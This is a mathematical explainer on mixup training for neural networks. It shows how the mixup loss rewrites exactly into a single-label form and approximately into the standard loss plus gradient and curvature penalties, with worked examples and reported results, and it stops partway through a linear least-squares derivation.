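# How mixup training reduces to a standard loss plus penalty terms

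## Mixup training, and why noisy inputs act like a penalty

Mixup is a method of training neural networks on blends of pairs of examples instead of on the examples themselves. A program picks two training images at random, say a cat and a dog, and draws a number λ between 0 and 1. It then averages the two images pixel by pixel with weights λ and 1−λ, and averages their labels with the same weights. If λ is 0.7, the network trains on an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, with a label in the same proportions. Four researchers proposed the method in 2017, and it lowered error rates on several standard tests with almost no extra computation.

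It is not obvious why blended images, which look like no real photograph, should make good training data. One explanation comes from rewriting the mixup loss, first by algebra and then by approximation, as the ordinary loss plus terms that grow with the slope and curvature of the network. This technique goes back to work from the 1990s on adding random noise to a network's inputs.

### Losses, outputs and derivatives

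A network with weights w turns an input x into an output f(x). When there are two classes, f(x) is one raw score, the logit, and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) that the label is 1. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the output fits the label y. The standard loss is its average over the n training examples,

L_std = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

and training adjusts w to bring it down.

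For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. Substituting the sigmoid and simplifying gives

ℓ = log(1 + e^f) − y·f.

Two-class cross-entropy has the form h(f) − y·f, with h(f) = log(1 + e^f). This makes it label-linear, meaning that the label y appears only once, as a multiplier of the output f. With many classes, f and y become vectors, h(f) becomes log Σ_k e^(f_k), and y·f becomes a dot product. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) uses this vector form. Squared error expands to ½f² − y·f + ½y², which also fits the form except for ½y², a term that depends only on the label and so doesn't affect the weights. For two-class cross-entropy, h′(f) is the predicted probability p and h″(f) = p(1 − p), so h′(f) − y is the prediction error.

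Two derivatives of f matter throughout. The input gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of the input changes, while the weights stay fixed. (Training itself follows a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to w.) The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. It measures curvature, and it is zero for a linear function. A Taylor expansion uses both to predict the output a step δ away:

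f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²f(x)δ.

The second-order expansion is accurate for small steps but can be poor for large ones. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, it gives 1.33 when δ = 0.1, and the true value is 1.331. When δ = 1, it gives 7, and the true value is 8.

### The mixup loss

Mixup replaces the average over examples by an average over all pairs of examples and over the mixing weight λ:

L_mix = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j E_λ[ ℓ( f(λx_i + (1−λ)x_j), λy_i + (1−λ)y_j ) ].

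E_λ is the average over random draws of λ. In practice, the program shuffles each small batch of examples, blends the batch with its shuffled copy, and takes one training step on the result. This samples from the average instead of computing the full sum.

The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density on [0, 1] is proportional to λ^(α−1)(1−λ)^(α−1). Its mean is always 1/2, but its shape depends on α. For small α, most weights are near 0 or 1, so most blends are one image with a faint trace of another. At α = 1 every weight is equally likely, and for large α nearly all blends are close to equal. As α goes to 0, mixup approaches ordinary training.

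| α | Draws within 0.1 of 0 or 1 | Draws within 0.1 of 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 67% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 57% |
| 32 | practically none | 89% |

### The 2017 proposal

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced the method and its name in *mixup* (2017). Their concern was that the standard loss measures the network's error only at the n training points. A network with about as many parameters as there are examples can lower that loss by memorising them, and its behaviour away from them is then unpredictable. Chapelle and colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2000, vicinal risk minimisation, which trains on virtual examples drawn from a distribution around each training example. Flipping and rotating images is a familiar case, but deciding which changes preserve the label takes domain knowledge, and the method creates no link between examples of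 different classes. Mixup needs no such knowledge, and most of its virtual examples lie between classes.

Mixup assumes that a network should behave linearly between training examples. Zhang and colleagues defended this assumption because linear functions are simple and cannot oscillate wildly between the points they have to fit. They also compared trained networks at points between pairs of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network trained with mixup predicted a class belonging to neither image less often than one trained without mixup, and its input gradients were smaller. The paper does not derive the smaller gradients from the mixup loss.

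"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" set α to 0.2 or 0.4 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and reported that large values made the networks underfit there. On the CIFAR sets it used α = 1. Mixup cut ResNet-50's ImageNet error from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200 passes through the data, but only from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90. With a smaller network, PreAct ResNet-18, error fell from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on the harder CIFAR-100. On spoken commands, mixup cut error from 4.6% to 3.4% for the larger of two networks but raised it from 10.3% to 11.3% for the smaller, LeNet.

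Zhang and colleagues replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Ordinary training then ended at 73.9% test error, and mixup with α = 32 ended at 30.9%. Mixup also helped against adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. A one-step attack with full access to the network produced 90.7% errors after ordinary training and 75.2% after mixup, but a ten-step attack made both networks fail on almost every input. Zhang and colleagues admit that they have no good theory of which α works best.

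In 2025 and 2026, mixup is a routine setting in image-training recipes, such as the 300-epoch one in *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026). Van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0*, used a variant to train Google DeepMind's wildlife-sound model, blending several recordings and labelling every species in the blend as fully present. How much mixup helps depends on the rest of the recipe. Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026), in *TreemapMix*, trained four vision transformers on ImageNet and found that mixup beat training without augmentation on all four, but beat ordinary single-image augmentation only on the largest, by 80.84% accuracy to 80.28%.

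### Small input noise as a penalty

The vicinal framework covers both mixup and a much older method, training with noisy inputs. In the older method, the virtual examples are drawn from a small Gaussian around each input and keep that input's label. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derives the effect of this noise on a network trained with squared error. The one-dimensional case is enough to show the effect.

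Add noise ξ with mean 0 and variance σ² to the input x, and expand the output to second order:

f(x + ξ) ≈ f + f′ξ + ½f″ξ²,

where f, f′ and f″ all stand for values at the clean point x. Subtract the label, square, and keep terms up to ξ²:

(f(x + ξ) − y)² ≈ (f − y)² + 2(f − y)f′ξ + [f′² + (f − y)f″]ξ².

Now average over the noise. The term in ξ vanishes, because the noise is as likely to push one way as the other, and ξ² averages to σ²:

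E(f(x + ξ) − y)² ≈ (f − y)² + σ²[f′² + (f − y)f″].

So training on noisy inputs is approximately the same as training on clean inputs with an extra term in the loss. This term scales with the noise variance and has a gradient part, f′², and a curvature part, (f − y)f″.

The gradient part is never negative, and it pushes the network towards being flat around its training points. The curvature part can take either sign, depending on whether the output is above or below the label. Take f(x) = x² at x = 1, where f = 1, f′ = 2 and f″ = 2. With the label 0 the bracket is 4 + 2 = 6, and with the label 2 it is 4 − 2 = 2. With the label 4 it is 4 − 6 = −2, so a little noise lowers the expected loss, and the whole bracket is only loosely a "penalty". The approximation is accurate only when the noise is small. For the label 0 and Gaussian noise, the exact expected loss is 1 + 6σ² + 3σ⁴. At σ = 0.1 the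 formula gives 1.06 against a true 1.0603, but at σ = 1 it gives 7 against 10.

Bishop's main result was that the curvature part drops out at the minimum. The function that minimises the ordinary squared error returns, for each x, the average of the labels that occur at that x. Small noise moves this minimiser only by an amount of order σ². At the minimum, then, f − y averages over the labels to something of order σ², and since σ² already multiplies the curvature part, its contribution is of order σ⁴ and negligible. What remains is σ²f′², a classical smoothness penalty of the kind named after Tikhonov. The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach that minimiser, and it concerns the minimum only. Partway through training, the curvature part is still there. (Readers who check the original will find an extra factor of ½ on the curvature part of the squared-error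 formula. The expansion does not produce it, and Bishop's own cross-entropy formula lacks it.)

With many input dimensions and independent noise in each, f′² becomes the squared length of the input gradient and f″ the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinates. For a label-linear loss the same steps lead to

E[ℓ] ≈ h(f) − y·f + (σ²/2)[h″(f)f′² + (h′(f) − y)f″].

For cross-entropy, the gradient part is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is largest when the predicted probability p is 1/2 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

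### Dropout as a precedent

At each training step, dropout sets each input feature to 0 with probability δ and otherwise multiplies it by 1/(1 − δ), so the noisy input x̃ equals the original input x on average. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied it for generalised linear models, where the output is a weighted sum f = x·β of the features and the loss is linear in the label.

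The argument has two stages. The first is exact. The label enters the loss only through −y·f, and f is linear in the input, so the noise averages out of that term. Dropout's entire effect is therefore to add E[h(x̃·β)] − h(x·β) to the expected loss. This quantity doesn't involve the labels and is never negative because h is convex, so "penalty" is an accurate word for it here. The second stage uses a Taylor expansion to approximate it as ½h″(x·β)·Var(x̃·β), which is again the gradient part. There is no curvature part because f is linear.

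Wager and colleagues also checked the approximation. For logistic regression with Gaussian noise, it somewhat overestimated the penalty when p was near 1/2 and underestimated it when predictions were very confident. On a text-classification task, it stayed close to the exact penalty for most of training and became slightly less accurate near the end, as the model's predictions became confident.

Deep networks are harder to analyze because f is no longer linear in any convenient variable. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) derives dropout penalties for them in terms of the derivatives of the model and the loss. It also separates out a second effect, caused by the randomness of individual training steps, that no analysis of the average loss can capture. Any account of mixup that starts from L_mix could, in principle, miss a similar effect.

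### How mixup differs from small noise

Mixup also perturbs inputs, so the same method applies. The blended input is x_i + (1−λ)(x_j − x_i), the first example plus a step towards the second. Bishop could make σ as small as he liked, but mixup steps are often large. Measured from the nearer example, the average step is about 10% of the distance between the two at α = 0.2 and 25% at α = 1. Two random photographs are far apart, so a quarter of the distance between them is a large step for a second-order expansion.

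The steps also run along the lines that join data points, so the network's slope in directions that no pair of examples spans has no effect. Averaged over all partners j, the step from x_i is (1−λ)(x̄ − x_i), which points towards the mean x̄ of the training inputs. Because this average isn't zero, the first-order term that cancelled in the noise calculation remains.

Mixup also changes the label along with the input. Carratino and colleagues identify this as its unusual feature, since earlier methods perturbed inputs or labels but not both in a linked way. The linked change breaks the first stage of the dropout argument, where the label part of the loss averaged out because y was fixed.

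Blending the labels also matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared mixup with simpler alternatives, training PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two strengths of weight decay. At the better strength for each method, ordinary training gave 5.18% error, Gaussian input noise at its best level gave 5.04%, and blending images but keeping the label of the nearer original gave 5.17%. Blending the labels too reduced the error to 4.24%.

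## The exact rewriting: mixed inputs with a single label

The dropout argument failed for mixup because mixup changes the label as well as the input. An exact identity removes this obstacle. For any label-linear loss, the mixup loss equals an average loss on blended inputs in which each example keeps its original label, if λ is drawn from a different distribution. The proof uses only algebra and elementary probability, with no Taylor expansion. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár published the identity in a 2017 blog post, *mixup: Data-Dependent Data Augmentation*, soon after the mixup paper appeared.

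### Splitting the loss between the two labels

Write x̃ = λx_i + (1−λ)x_j for the blended input. The mixup loss on this input is

h(f(x̃)) − [λy_i + (1−λ)y_j]·f(x̃).

Since λ and 1−λ add up to 1, h(f(x̃)) is the same as λh(f(x̃)) + (1−λ)h(f(x̃)). Grouping the terms in λ and the terms in 1−λ gives

ℓ(f(x̃), λy_i + (1−λ)y_j) = λ·ℓ(f(x̃), y_i) + (1−λ)·ℓ(f(x̃), y_j).

So a program can run the network once on the blended image, compute the ordinary loss against each of the two original labels, and average the two losses. The documentation of Composer, MosaicML's training library, describes this method of blending the losses instead of the labels as a trick for cross-entropy.

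### Turning the weight into a coin flip

Let B be a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability λ and 0 otherwise. Its average is λ, so the blended loss equals the average over B of

B·ℓ(f(x̃), y_i) + (1−B)·ℓ(f(x̃), y_j).

In the cat and dog example, the image that is 70% cat gets the plain label "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%. On average, the loss is the same as with the blended label.

So far the program draws λ and then flips the coin, but this order can be reversed. The joint density of λ and B is p(λ)·λ when B = 1 and p(λ)·(1−λ) when B = 0. For mixup, p(λ) is proportional to λ^(α−1)(1−λ)^(α−1). Multiplying by λ raises the first exponent by one, so λ given B = 1 follows Beta(α+1, α). Multiplying by 1−λ raises the second exponent by one, so λ given B = 0 follows Beta(α, α+1). The probability that B = 1 is the mean of λ, which is 1/2. The program can therefore flip a fair coin first,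 then draw λ from Beta(α+1, α) if B = 1 and from Beta(α, α+1) if B = 0. The Beta family is called conjugate to the coin flip because conditioning on the result of the flip turns one Beta distribution into another.

### Merging the two halves

With the draws in this order, the mixup loss is

L_mix = (1/2n²) Σ_i Σ_j E_{λ∼Beta(α+1, α)}[ ℓ(f(x̃), y_i) ] + (1/2n²) Σ_i Σ_j E_{λ∼Beta(α, α+1)}[ ℓ(f(x̃), y_j) ].

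In the terms with y_j, the example that keeps its label is x_j, and its share of the blend is 1−λ. When λ follows Beta(α, α+1), 1−λ follows Beta(α+1, α). So in every term, the share of the example that keeps its label follows Beta(α+1, α). The double sum contains each pair in both orders, so swapping the names i and j in the y_j terms turns them into the y_i terms. The two halves are equal, and

L_mix = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j E_{λ∼Beta(α+1, α)}[ ℓ( f(λx_i + (1−λ)x_j), y_i ) ].

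This is the single-label form, and Beta(α+1, α) is the reweighted Beta distribution. For α = 1, where mixup draws λ uniformly, the reweighted density is 2λ, so the example that keeps its label is more likely to have a large share of the mixed input than a small one.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, give the proof line by line for the more general case where λ follows Beta(α, β). The coin then comes up 1 with probability α/(α+β), and the same steps lead to a mixture:

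α/(α+β) · Beta(α+1, β) + β/(α+β) · Beta(β+1, α).

The two weights are equal only when α = β, although the paper calls the mixture uniform. Setting β = α also makes both components Beta(α+1, α).

### Which way round the Beta goes

The final formula in Huszár's post draws λ, the share of the example that keeps its label, from Beta(α, α+1), but it should be Beta(α+1, α). The error comes from the reversal step, where he writes the distribution of λ given the coin z as Beta(α+1−z, α+z) instead of Beta(α+z, α+1−z).

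Huszár's code draws λ correctly, with `beta(alpha+1, alpha)`. The Python library NumPy takes these arguments in the standard order, not a different one, as he says when explaining the discrepancy. His description of a plot for α = 0.1 also fits the code. He reports that roughly 80% of the sampled λ lie above 0.9, so most blends stay close to the original point. The figure is 80.5% under Beta(1.1, 0.1) and below 1% under Beta(0.1, 1.1). *Data Interpolating Prediction* (Shimada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) cites the post for the proof and states the result with Beta(α+1, α).

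The step t = 1−λ follows Beta(α, α+1), with the parameters in that order. The blended input is x_i + t(x_j − x_i), so t is how far it has moved from x_i, the example that keeps its label, toward x_j.

### A check with two points

Suppose the training set has two points, x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1. Let α = 1, and let f(x) = x and h(f) = f²/2, so the loss is f²/2 − yf. Only blends of the two different points depend on λ.

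When λ is the share of the point at 1, the blended input and the blended label are both λ, so the mixup loss is λ²/2 − λ² = −λ²/2. The average of λ² for a uniform λ is 1/3, so the expected loss is −1/6. When λ is the share of the point at 0, the input and label are both 1−λ, and the expected loss is again −1/6.

The single-label form draws λ with density 2λ. There are two cases to average:

- If the point at 0 keeps its label, the input is 1−λ and the label is 0. The loss is (1−λ)²/2, and its average is 1/12.
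- If the point at 1 keeps its label, the input is λ and the label is 1. The loss is λ²/2 − λ, and its average is 1/4 − 2/3 = −5/12.

The mean of 1/12 and −5/12 is −1/6, as before. Neither case gives −1/6, so the identity holds only after averaging over both orders of the pair. With Beta(1, 2) instead of Beta(2, 1), the two cases are 1/4 and −1/4, which average to 0, so the order of Beta's arguments matters.

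### Conjugacy is a convenience

Nothing in the argument depends on the Beta family. Suppose λ has any density p on [0, 1], and consider how example i could end up keeping its label with share λ in a blend with example j. It could be the first member of the pair, in which case the program drew λ, with density p(λ). Or it could be the second member, in which case the program drew 1−λ, with density p(1−λ). Either way the coin picks its label with probability λ. The reweighted density is therefore

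λ[p(λ) + p(1−λ)].

The reweighted density integrates to 1 because the means of λ and 1−λ add up to 1. If p is symmetric around 1/2, the formula becomes 2λp(λ), which for Beta(α, α) is the density of Beta(α+1, α). Conjugacy only makes the reweighted distribution a familiar one that standard software can sample from. λ doesn't need a density either. For instance, if a program always uses λ = 0.7, the example that keeps its label has share 0.7 with probability 0.7 and share 0.3 with probability 0.3.

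Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019) prove this general version in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*. They call the single-label form directional adversarial training because adversarial training also moves an input and keeps its label. The comparison is loose because adversarial training picks the direction that increases the loss most, while here the direction is random.

Asymmetric mixing distributions give no losses that symmetric ones don't. In the general formula, the reweighted density depends on p only through p(λ) + p(1−λ), so Beta(3, 1), Beta(1, 3), and an equal mixture of the two all produce exactly the same loss. Carratino and colleagues use the same symmetry to fold λ onto [1/2, 1], but they keep the labels blended.

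Not every way of drawing λ in the single-label form corresponds to mixup. A density q does so only if q(λ)/q(1−λ) = λ/(1−λ), which for a Beta(a, b) density means a = b + 1. Archambault and colleagues studied the other cases using "untied" mixup, which blends the images with weight λ but the labels with a different weight γ(λ). They prove that every single-label scheme is equivalent to some untied mixup scheme.

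They then searched informally for better settings, training PreAct ResNet-18 up to 100 times per setting. On CIFAR-100, the best untied scheme they found corresponds to a single-label draw from Beta(1.4, 0.7). It reached 21.86% error, against 21.94% for the best ordinary mixup, whose single-label draw is from Beta(1.9, 0.9). On CIFAR-10, both reached about 4.17%. The CIFAR-100 gain is small, and choosing the best result from a search slightly exaggerates it. At least in these tests, mixup's rule of using the same weight for images and labels barely increases error.

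*A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (Park, Yun and Chun, 2022) extends the single-label form to other ways of combining images, such as CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. A mask M determines which pixels come from which image, and the labels still mix in proportion λ. The paper assumes that λ comes from a distribution with a conjugate prior, but the general formula holds without this assumption. However, merging the two halves requires 1 − M for weight 1−λ to have the same distribution as M for weight λ, a condition the theorem does not list. Ordinary mixup satisfies this condition because its mask is λ at every pixel. CutMix doesn't, because what remains after cutting out a rectangle is not usually a rectangle. The splitting and the coin flip still work for CutMix, but the two halves stay separate. The example that keeps its label supplies the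 patch in one half and the surroundings in the other.

### What kind of augmentation this is

Huszár liked the single-label form because it removes the blended labels, which he considered the strangest part of mixup. The result looks like ordinary data augmentation, which distorts an image and keeps its label, except that here the distortion moves the image towards another training image.

It is still an odd augmentation, because the example that keeps its label sometimes makes up less than half of the blend. This happens a quarter of the time for α = 1 and about 10% of the time for α = 0.2. At α = 1, then, a quarter of the images labeled "cat" are mostly something else, unless the partner happens to be another cat. The identity is therefore compatible with the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which blending images but keeping the label of the nearer original helped very little. The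 single-label version of mixup keeps the nearer label only with probability equal to its share of the blend, and otherwise keeps the farther one.

The partner's label y_j no longer appears in the formula, so Huszár points out that mixup could use unlabelled images as partners. This would be a new method rather than a rewriting of the old one, because an unlabelled image can't be the example that keeps its label. He plotted the result on the two-moons data, a toy set of two interlocking crescents, using 10,000 unlabelled points as partners. The blended points did not follow the crescents closely, since straight lines between points on a curve leave the curve.

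### What the identity assumes

The loss must be linear in the label, apart from terms that don't involve the network. Squared error is a borderline case. Its leftover term ½y² is not linear in y, so the two sides differ by a constant:

½(f − λy_i − (1−λ)y_j)² = λ·½(f − y_i)² + (1−λ)·½(f − y_j)² − ½λ(1−λ)(y_i − y_j)².

The last term doesn't contain f, so it changes only the reported value of the loss. In the two-point example, f passes through every blended point, so the mixup squared error is 0. The single-label form averages 1/12 on the blends of the two points.

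The identity fails for absolute error |f − y|. Blending labels 0 and 1 equally gives 0.5. If f = 2, the loss on the blended label is 1.5, and so is the average of the two separate losses. If f = 0.5, the blended label gives a loss of 0, while the separate losses average 0.5. The gap depends on the output, so the two losses can have different gradients.

The merging step also requires each pair to be equally likely in either order. Random pairing guarantees this, but some variants of mixup would not. For example, if each image were blended only with its nearest neighbour, some pairs would occur in only one order, because an image's nearest neighbour often has a different nearest neighbour of its own. The splitting and coin-flip steps would still hold, but the distribution of partners would change in the single-label form.

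The proof uses only the values of f at blended inputs, not its derivatives, so it works for any network, even if f has kinks, as ReLU networks do, or jumps. Zhang, Deng and colleagues state their lemma for twice-differentiable functions, but they need the derivatives only for the Taylor expansion that follows the single-label form.

### Equal on average, but noisier

The two forms have the same expected loss and therefore the same expected gradient, but individual training steps differ. For a given blended input, the mixup gradient is the average of the single-label gradient over the coin B. Averaging over one source of randomness can't increase variance, so the single-label gradient is at least as noisy as the mixup gradient.

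The size of the extra noise follows from the variance of a coin flip, which is λ(1−λ). Let ∇_w f be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the program draws a fresh pair and a fresh λ for every blend, then each blend in the single-label form has an additional gradient variance of

E[ λ(1−λ) · (y_i − y_j)² · ‖∇_w f(x̃)‖² ].

Pairs from the same class add no noise, because both labels are the same. For pairs from different classes, the noise is greatest when the two inputs are blended close to half and half.

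In the two-point example, let f(x) = wx with w = 1. Every blended label lies on the line, so the mixup gradient is zero for every draw and training with mixup leaves w unchanged. The single-label gradient is zero only on average. When the two different points are blended, this gradient has a variance of 1/20, or a standard deviation of about 0.22, so w keeps fluctuating around 1.

Shimada and colleagues trained both forms on the CIFAR datasets, with three runs of 200 passes through the training data for each setting. For both forms, they classified each test image by averaging the network's outputs over 500 random blends of that image with others. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

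| Network | Data set | α | Training error, blended labels | Training error, single label | Test error, blended labels | Test error, single label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 5.74 | 6.05 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.72 | 2.08 | 5.85 | 6.81 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 25.48 | 26.57 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3.08 | 7.38 | 25.45 | 27.73 |
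| PreAct ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 4.36 | 4.83 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 4.66 | 5.84 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 21.97 | 23.33 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1.43 | 3.87 | 22.31 | 23.75 |

The single-label form did worse in all eight comparisons, on both training and test images. Since the expected losses are the same, the likely cause is the extra noise, an example of the second effect that Wei and colleagues separated out for dropout. The test gap is also wider at α = 2 than at α = 1 for every network and data set, which fits the formula, because the average of λ(1−λ) rises from 1/6 to 1/5. The single-label form still beat training without any blending in six of the eight cases, so it kept most of mixup's benefit.

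The single-label networks fitted the training set less well and generalised less well, so the extra noise seems only to have hurt here, although Shimada and colleagues suggest that noise helps as a regulariser elsewhere in their experiments. Blended labels avoid the noise without extra computation. The network's output at x̃ is the same whichever label is drawn, so a single pass through the network is enough to average over both.

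Averaging over λ takes more computation, since each value of λ produces a different image. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations*, average over K values of λ by training on K blends of each pair instead of one. They prove that the variance of the gradient falls as K grows. In their tests, adding this to Puzzle Mix, a variant that chooses which regions of the two images to combine, lowered CIFAR-100 error with PreAct ResNet-18 from 20.6% to 19.2%. Each step needs K times as many gradient computations, and the gains level off once K is large enough.

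## First view: the standard loss plus three penalties at the original data points

In the single-label form, each example keeps its own label while its input moves a step t towards a random partner, so we can use Bishop's method for small noise, which expands the loss around the unmixed input and then averages over the steps. Zhang, Deng and colleagues did this in 2020. In Lemma 3.1, they rewrite the mixup loss as the standard loss plus three terms, R1, R2 and R3, and a remainder. The three terms involve only the network's outputs, slopes and curvatures at the original training points.

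### The expansion

Fix an example x_i with label y_i and a partner x_j, and write d = x_j − x_i for the vector from one to the other. The blended input is x_i + td. Let g(t) = f(x_i + td) be the network's output there. For a label-linear loss, the loss on the blend is a function of the single number t:

ψ(t) = h(g(t)) − y_i·g(t).

At t = 0 this is the example's ordinary loss. At t = 1 it is the loss on the partner's input with x_i's label. A second-order Taylor expansion at t = 0 gives

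ψ(t) = ψ(0) + ψ′(0)t + ½ψ″(0)t² + t²φ(t),

where φ(t) goes to 0 as t goes to 0.

The chain rule supplies the derivatives. The output changes along the segment at the rate g′ = ∇f·d, and this rate itself changes at the rate g″ = dᵀ∇²f d. Differentiating ψ once gives

ψ′ = h′(g)g′ − y_i g′ = [h′(g) − y_i]g′.

Both factors depend on t, so the product rule gives two terms for the second derivative:

ψ″ = h″(g)g′² + [h′(g) − y_i]g″.

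Now set t = 0, so that every derivative of f refers to the training point x_i, and average over t and over the partners. The program draws the two independently, so the averages separate. The average of d over all partners is x̄ − x_i, the vector from x_i to the mean of the data. The average of ddᵀ is the matrix

S_i = (1/n) Σ_j (x_j − x_i)(x_j − x_i)ᵀ,

which measures how far the data spread out from x_i in each direction. Writing f_i for f(x_i), the result is

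L_mix = L_std + R1 + R2 + R3 + E[t²φ(t)],

R1 = (E[t]/n) Σ_i (h′(f_i) − y_i) ∇f_i·(x̄ − x_i),

R2 = (E[t²]/2n) Σ_i h″(f_i) ∇f_iᵀS_i∇f_i,

R3 = (E[t²]/2n) Σ_i (h′(f_i) − y_i) tr(S_i∇²f_i).

The trace in R3 is the average of dᵀ∇²f_i d over the partners, and φ in the last term of L_mix is now an average over examples and partners.

The lemma is an exact equality only because the remainder contains everything the three penalties miss. Since φ(t) goes to 0 with t, the remainder is negligible for tiny steps, but the lemma gives no bound for steps as large as mixup's, which average 1/3 at α = 1. Zhang, Deng and colleagues drop the remainder and prove their theorems about the resulting quadratic approximation.

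The coin flip from the single-label form gives the averages of t and t². Take one blend with weight λ. With probability λ the first example keeps its label, and the step away from it is 1−λ. With probability 1−λ the second example keeps its label, and the step is λ. So for this blend

average of t = λ(1−λ) + (1−λ)λ = 2λ(1−λ),

average of t² = λ(1−λ)² + (1−λ)λ² = λ(1−λ).

For any distribution of λ, the average of t² is exactly half the average of t, so E[t²] = m/2, where m = E[t]. For Beta(α, α), m = α/(2α+1), which is 1/7 at α = 0.2 and 1/3 at α = 1.

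### What each term does

R1 multiplies the prediction error h′(f_i) − y_i by the change in output that the slope at x_i predicts for a move to the data mean. It is the first-order change in the loss from moving every input a fraction m of the way to the mean while the labels stay fixed. R1 is positive when this move makes predictions worse and negative when it makes them better.

For a more concrete version, suppose that the data are centred (x̄ = 0), that the loss is two-class cross-entropy, and that f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, as for linear models and ReLU networks without bias terms. Then

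R1 = (m/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i)f_i,

where p_i is the predicted probability of label 1. A training point on the correct side of the decision boundary contributes a positive amount, and a point on the wrong side contributes a negative amount. Zhang, Deng and colleagues restrict their robustness theorem to networks that have every training point on the correct side, which makes R1 non-negative. Even then, R1 does not grow steadily with confidence. The contribution of a correct point with label 1 is f/(1 + e^f), which rises until f is about 1.28, where p is 0.78, and then falls towards zero.

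R2 is the gradient penalty. The term ∇f_iᵀS_i∇f_i is the average over partners of [∇f_i·(x_j − x_i)]², the squared change in output that a linear approximation at x_i gives for a move all the way to the partner. This average can't be negative, so R2 is non-negative whenever h is convex, as it is for cross-entropy and squared error. For two-class cross-entropy, h″ = p(1−p), so R2 shrinks as predictions become confident, as the gradient part did for noise and dropout.

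R2 depends on the data through the matrix S_i. Bishop's penalty treats all input directions alike, but R2 doesn't penalize slope in directions where the training inputs don't vary. If one pixel is black in every training image, the network can be arbitrarily sensitive to that pixel without increasing R2. S_i equals the covariance matrix of the data plus (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ, so outlying examples tend to have larger penalties than central ones.

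R3 multiplies the prediction error by the curvature and can take either sign. For a point with label 1, the prediction error p − 1 is negative. If the output peaks sharply at this point, as it would if the network had memorised the example, the curvature is also negative, so R3 is positive. If the output curves upwards there, R3 is negative and lowers the loss. Bishop's reason for discarding the curvature part at the minimum doesn't apply to a network trained on a finite set in which each input occurs once with one label.

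With many classes, f has one component f_k per class. R1 and R3 become sums over classes, with error p_k − y_k for class k. In R2, the product h″·(∇f·d)² becomes the variance of ∇f_k·d over classes k, weighted by the predicted probabilities p_k. A slope that raises all the logits equally therefore adds no penalty, as expected, since it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

A small example shows the size of each term. The training points are x = −1 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, the loss is cross-entropy, f(x) = 2x and α = 1. The predicted probabilities of label 1 are 0.12 and 0.88, and the standard loss is 0.127. Here R1 = 0.079, R2 = 0.070 and R3 = 0, because f is linear. The quadratic approximation is therefore 0.276, while the exact mixup loss is 0.320. The three terms account for about 77% of the difference between the standard loss and the mixup loss. If the slope is −2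 instead, both points are on the wrong side of the boundary, and R1 is −0.59.

### Linear least squares, where the terms cancel

Mixup does not always flatten the network, so R2 can be misleading when it is considered separately from the lemma's other terms. Linear regression with squared error is one counterexample.

Centre the inputs so that x̄ = 0, and let f(x) = w·x and h(f) = f²/2. Then h′(f) = f, h″(f) = 1, ∇f = w, and the Hessian is zero, so R3 = 0. Write A for the average of f_i² over the training set and B for the average of y_i f_i. The standard loss, in the form h − y·f, is

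L_std = A/2 − B.

Since x̄ − x_i = −x_i, the slope factor in R1 is −w·x_i = −f_i, and

R1 = (m/n) Σ_i (f_i − y_i)(−f_i) = −mA + mB.

For R2, wᵀS_iw is the average over j of (f_j − f_i)². The outputs average to zero on centred data, so this equals A + f_i², and its average over i is 2A. With E[t²] = m/2,

R2 = (m/4)·2A = mA/2.

Adding the two gives

R1 + R2 = −mA/2 + mB = −m(A/2 − B) = −m·L_std.

There is no remainder, because the loss of a linear model is exactly quadratic in t. The mixup loss is therefore

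L_mix = (1−m)L_std,

and it has the same minimum as the standard loss. At α = 1, mixup multiplies the loss by 2/3, which affects training in the same way as a smaller learning rate. The fitted line does not change.

The mixed residuals confirm this without any expansion. Let e_i = f(x_i) − y_i. A linear model's output on a blend is the blend of its outputs, so the residual on the blend is λe_i + (1−λ)e_j. Squaring it and averaging over all pairs and over λ gives

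(1−m)·(average of e_i²) + m·(average of e_i)²,

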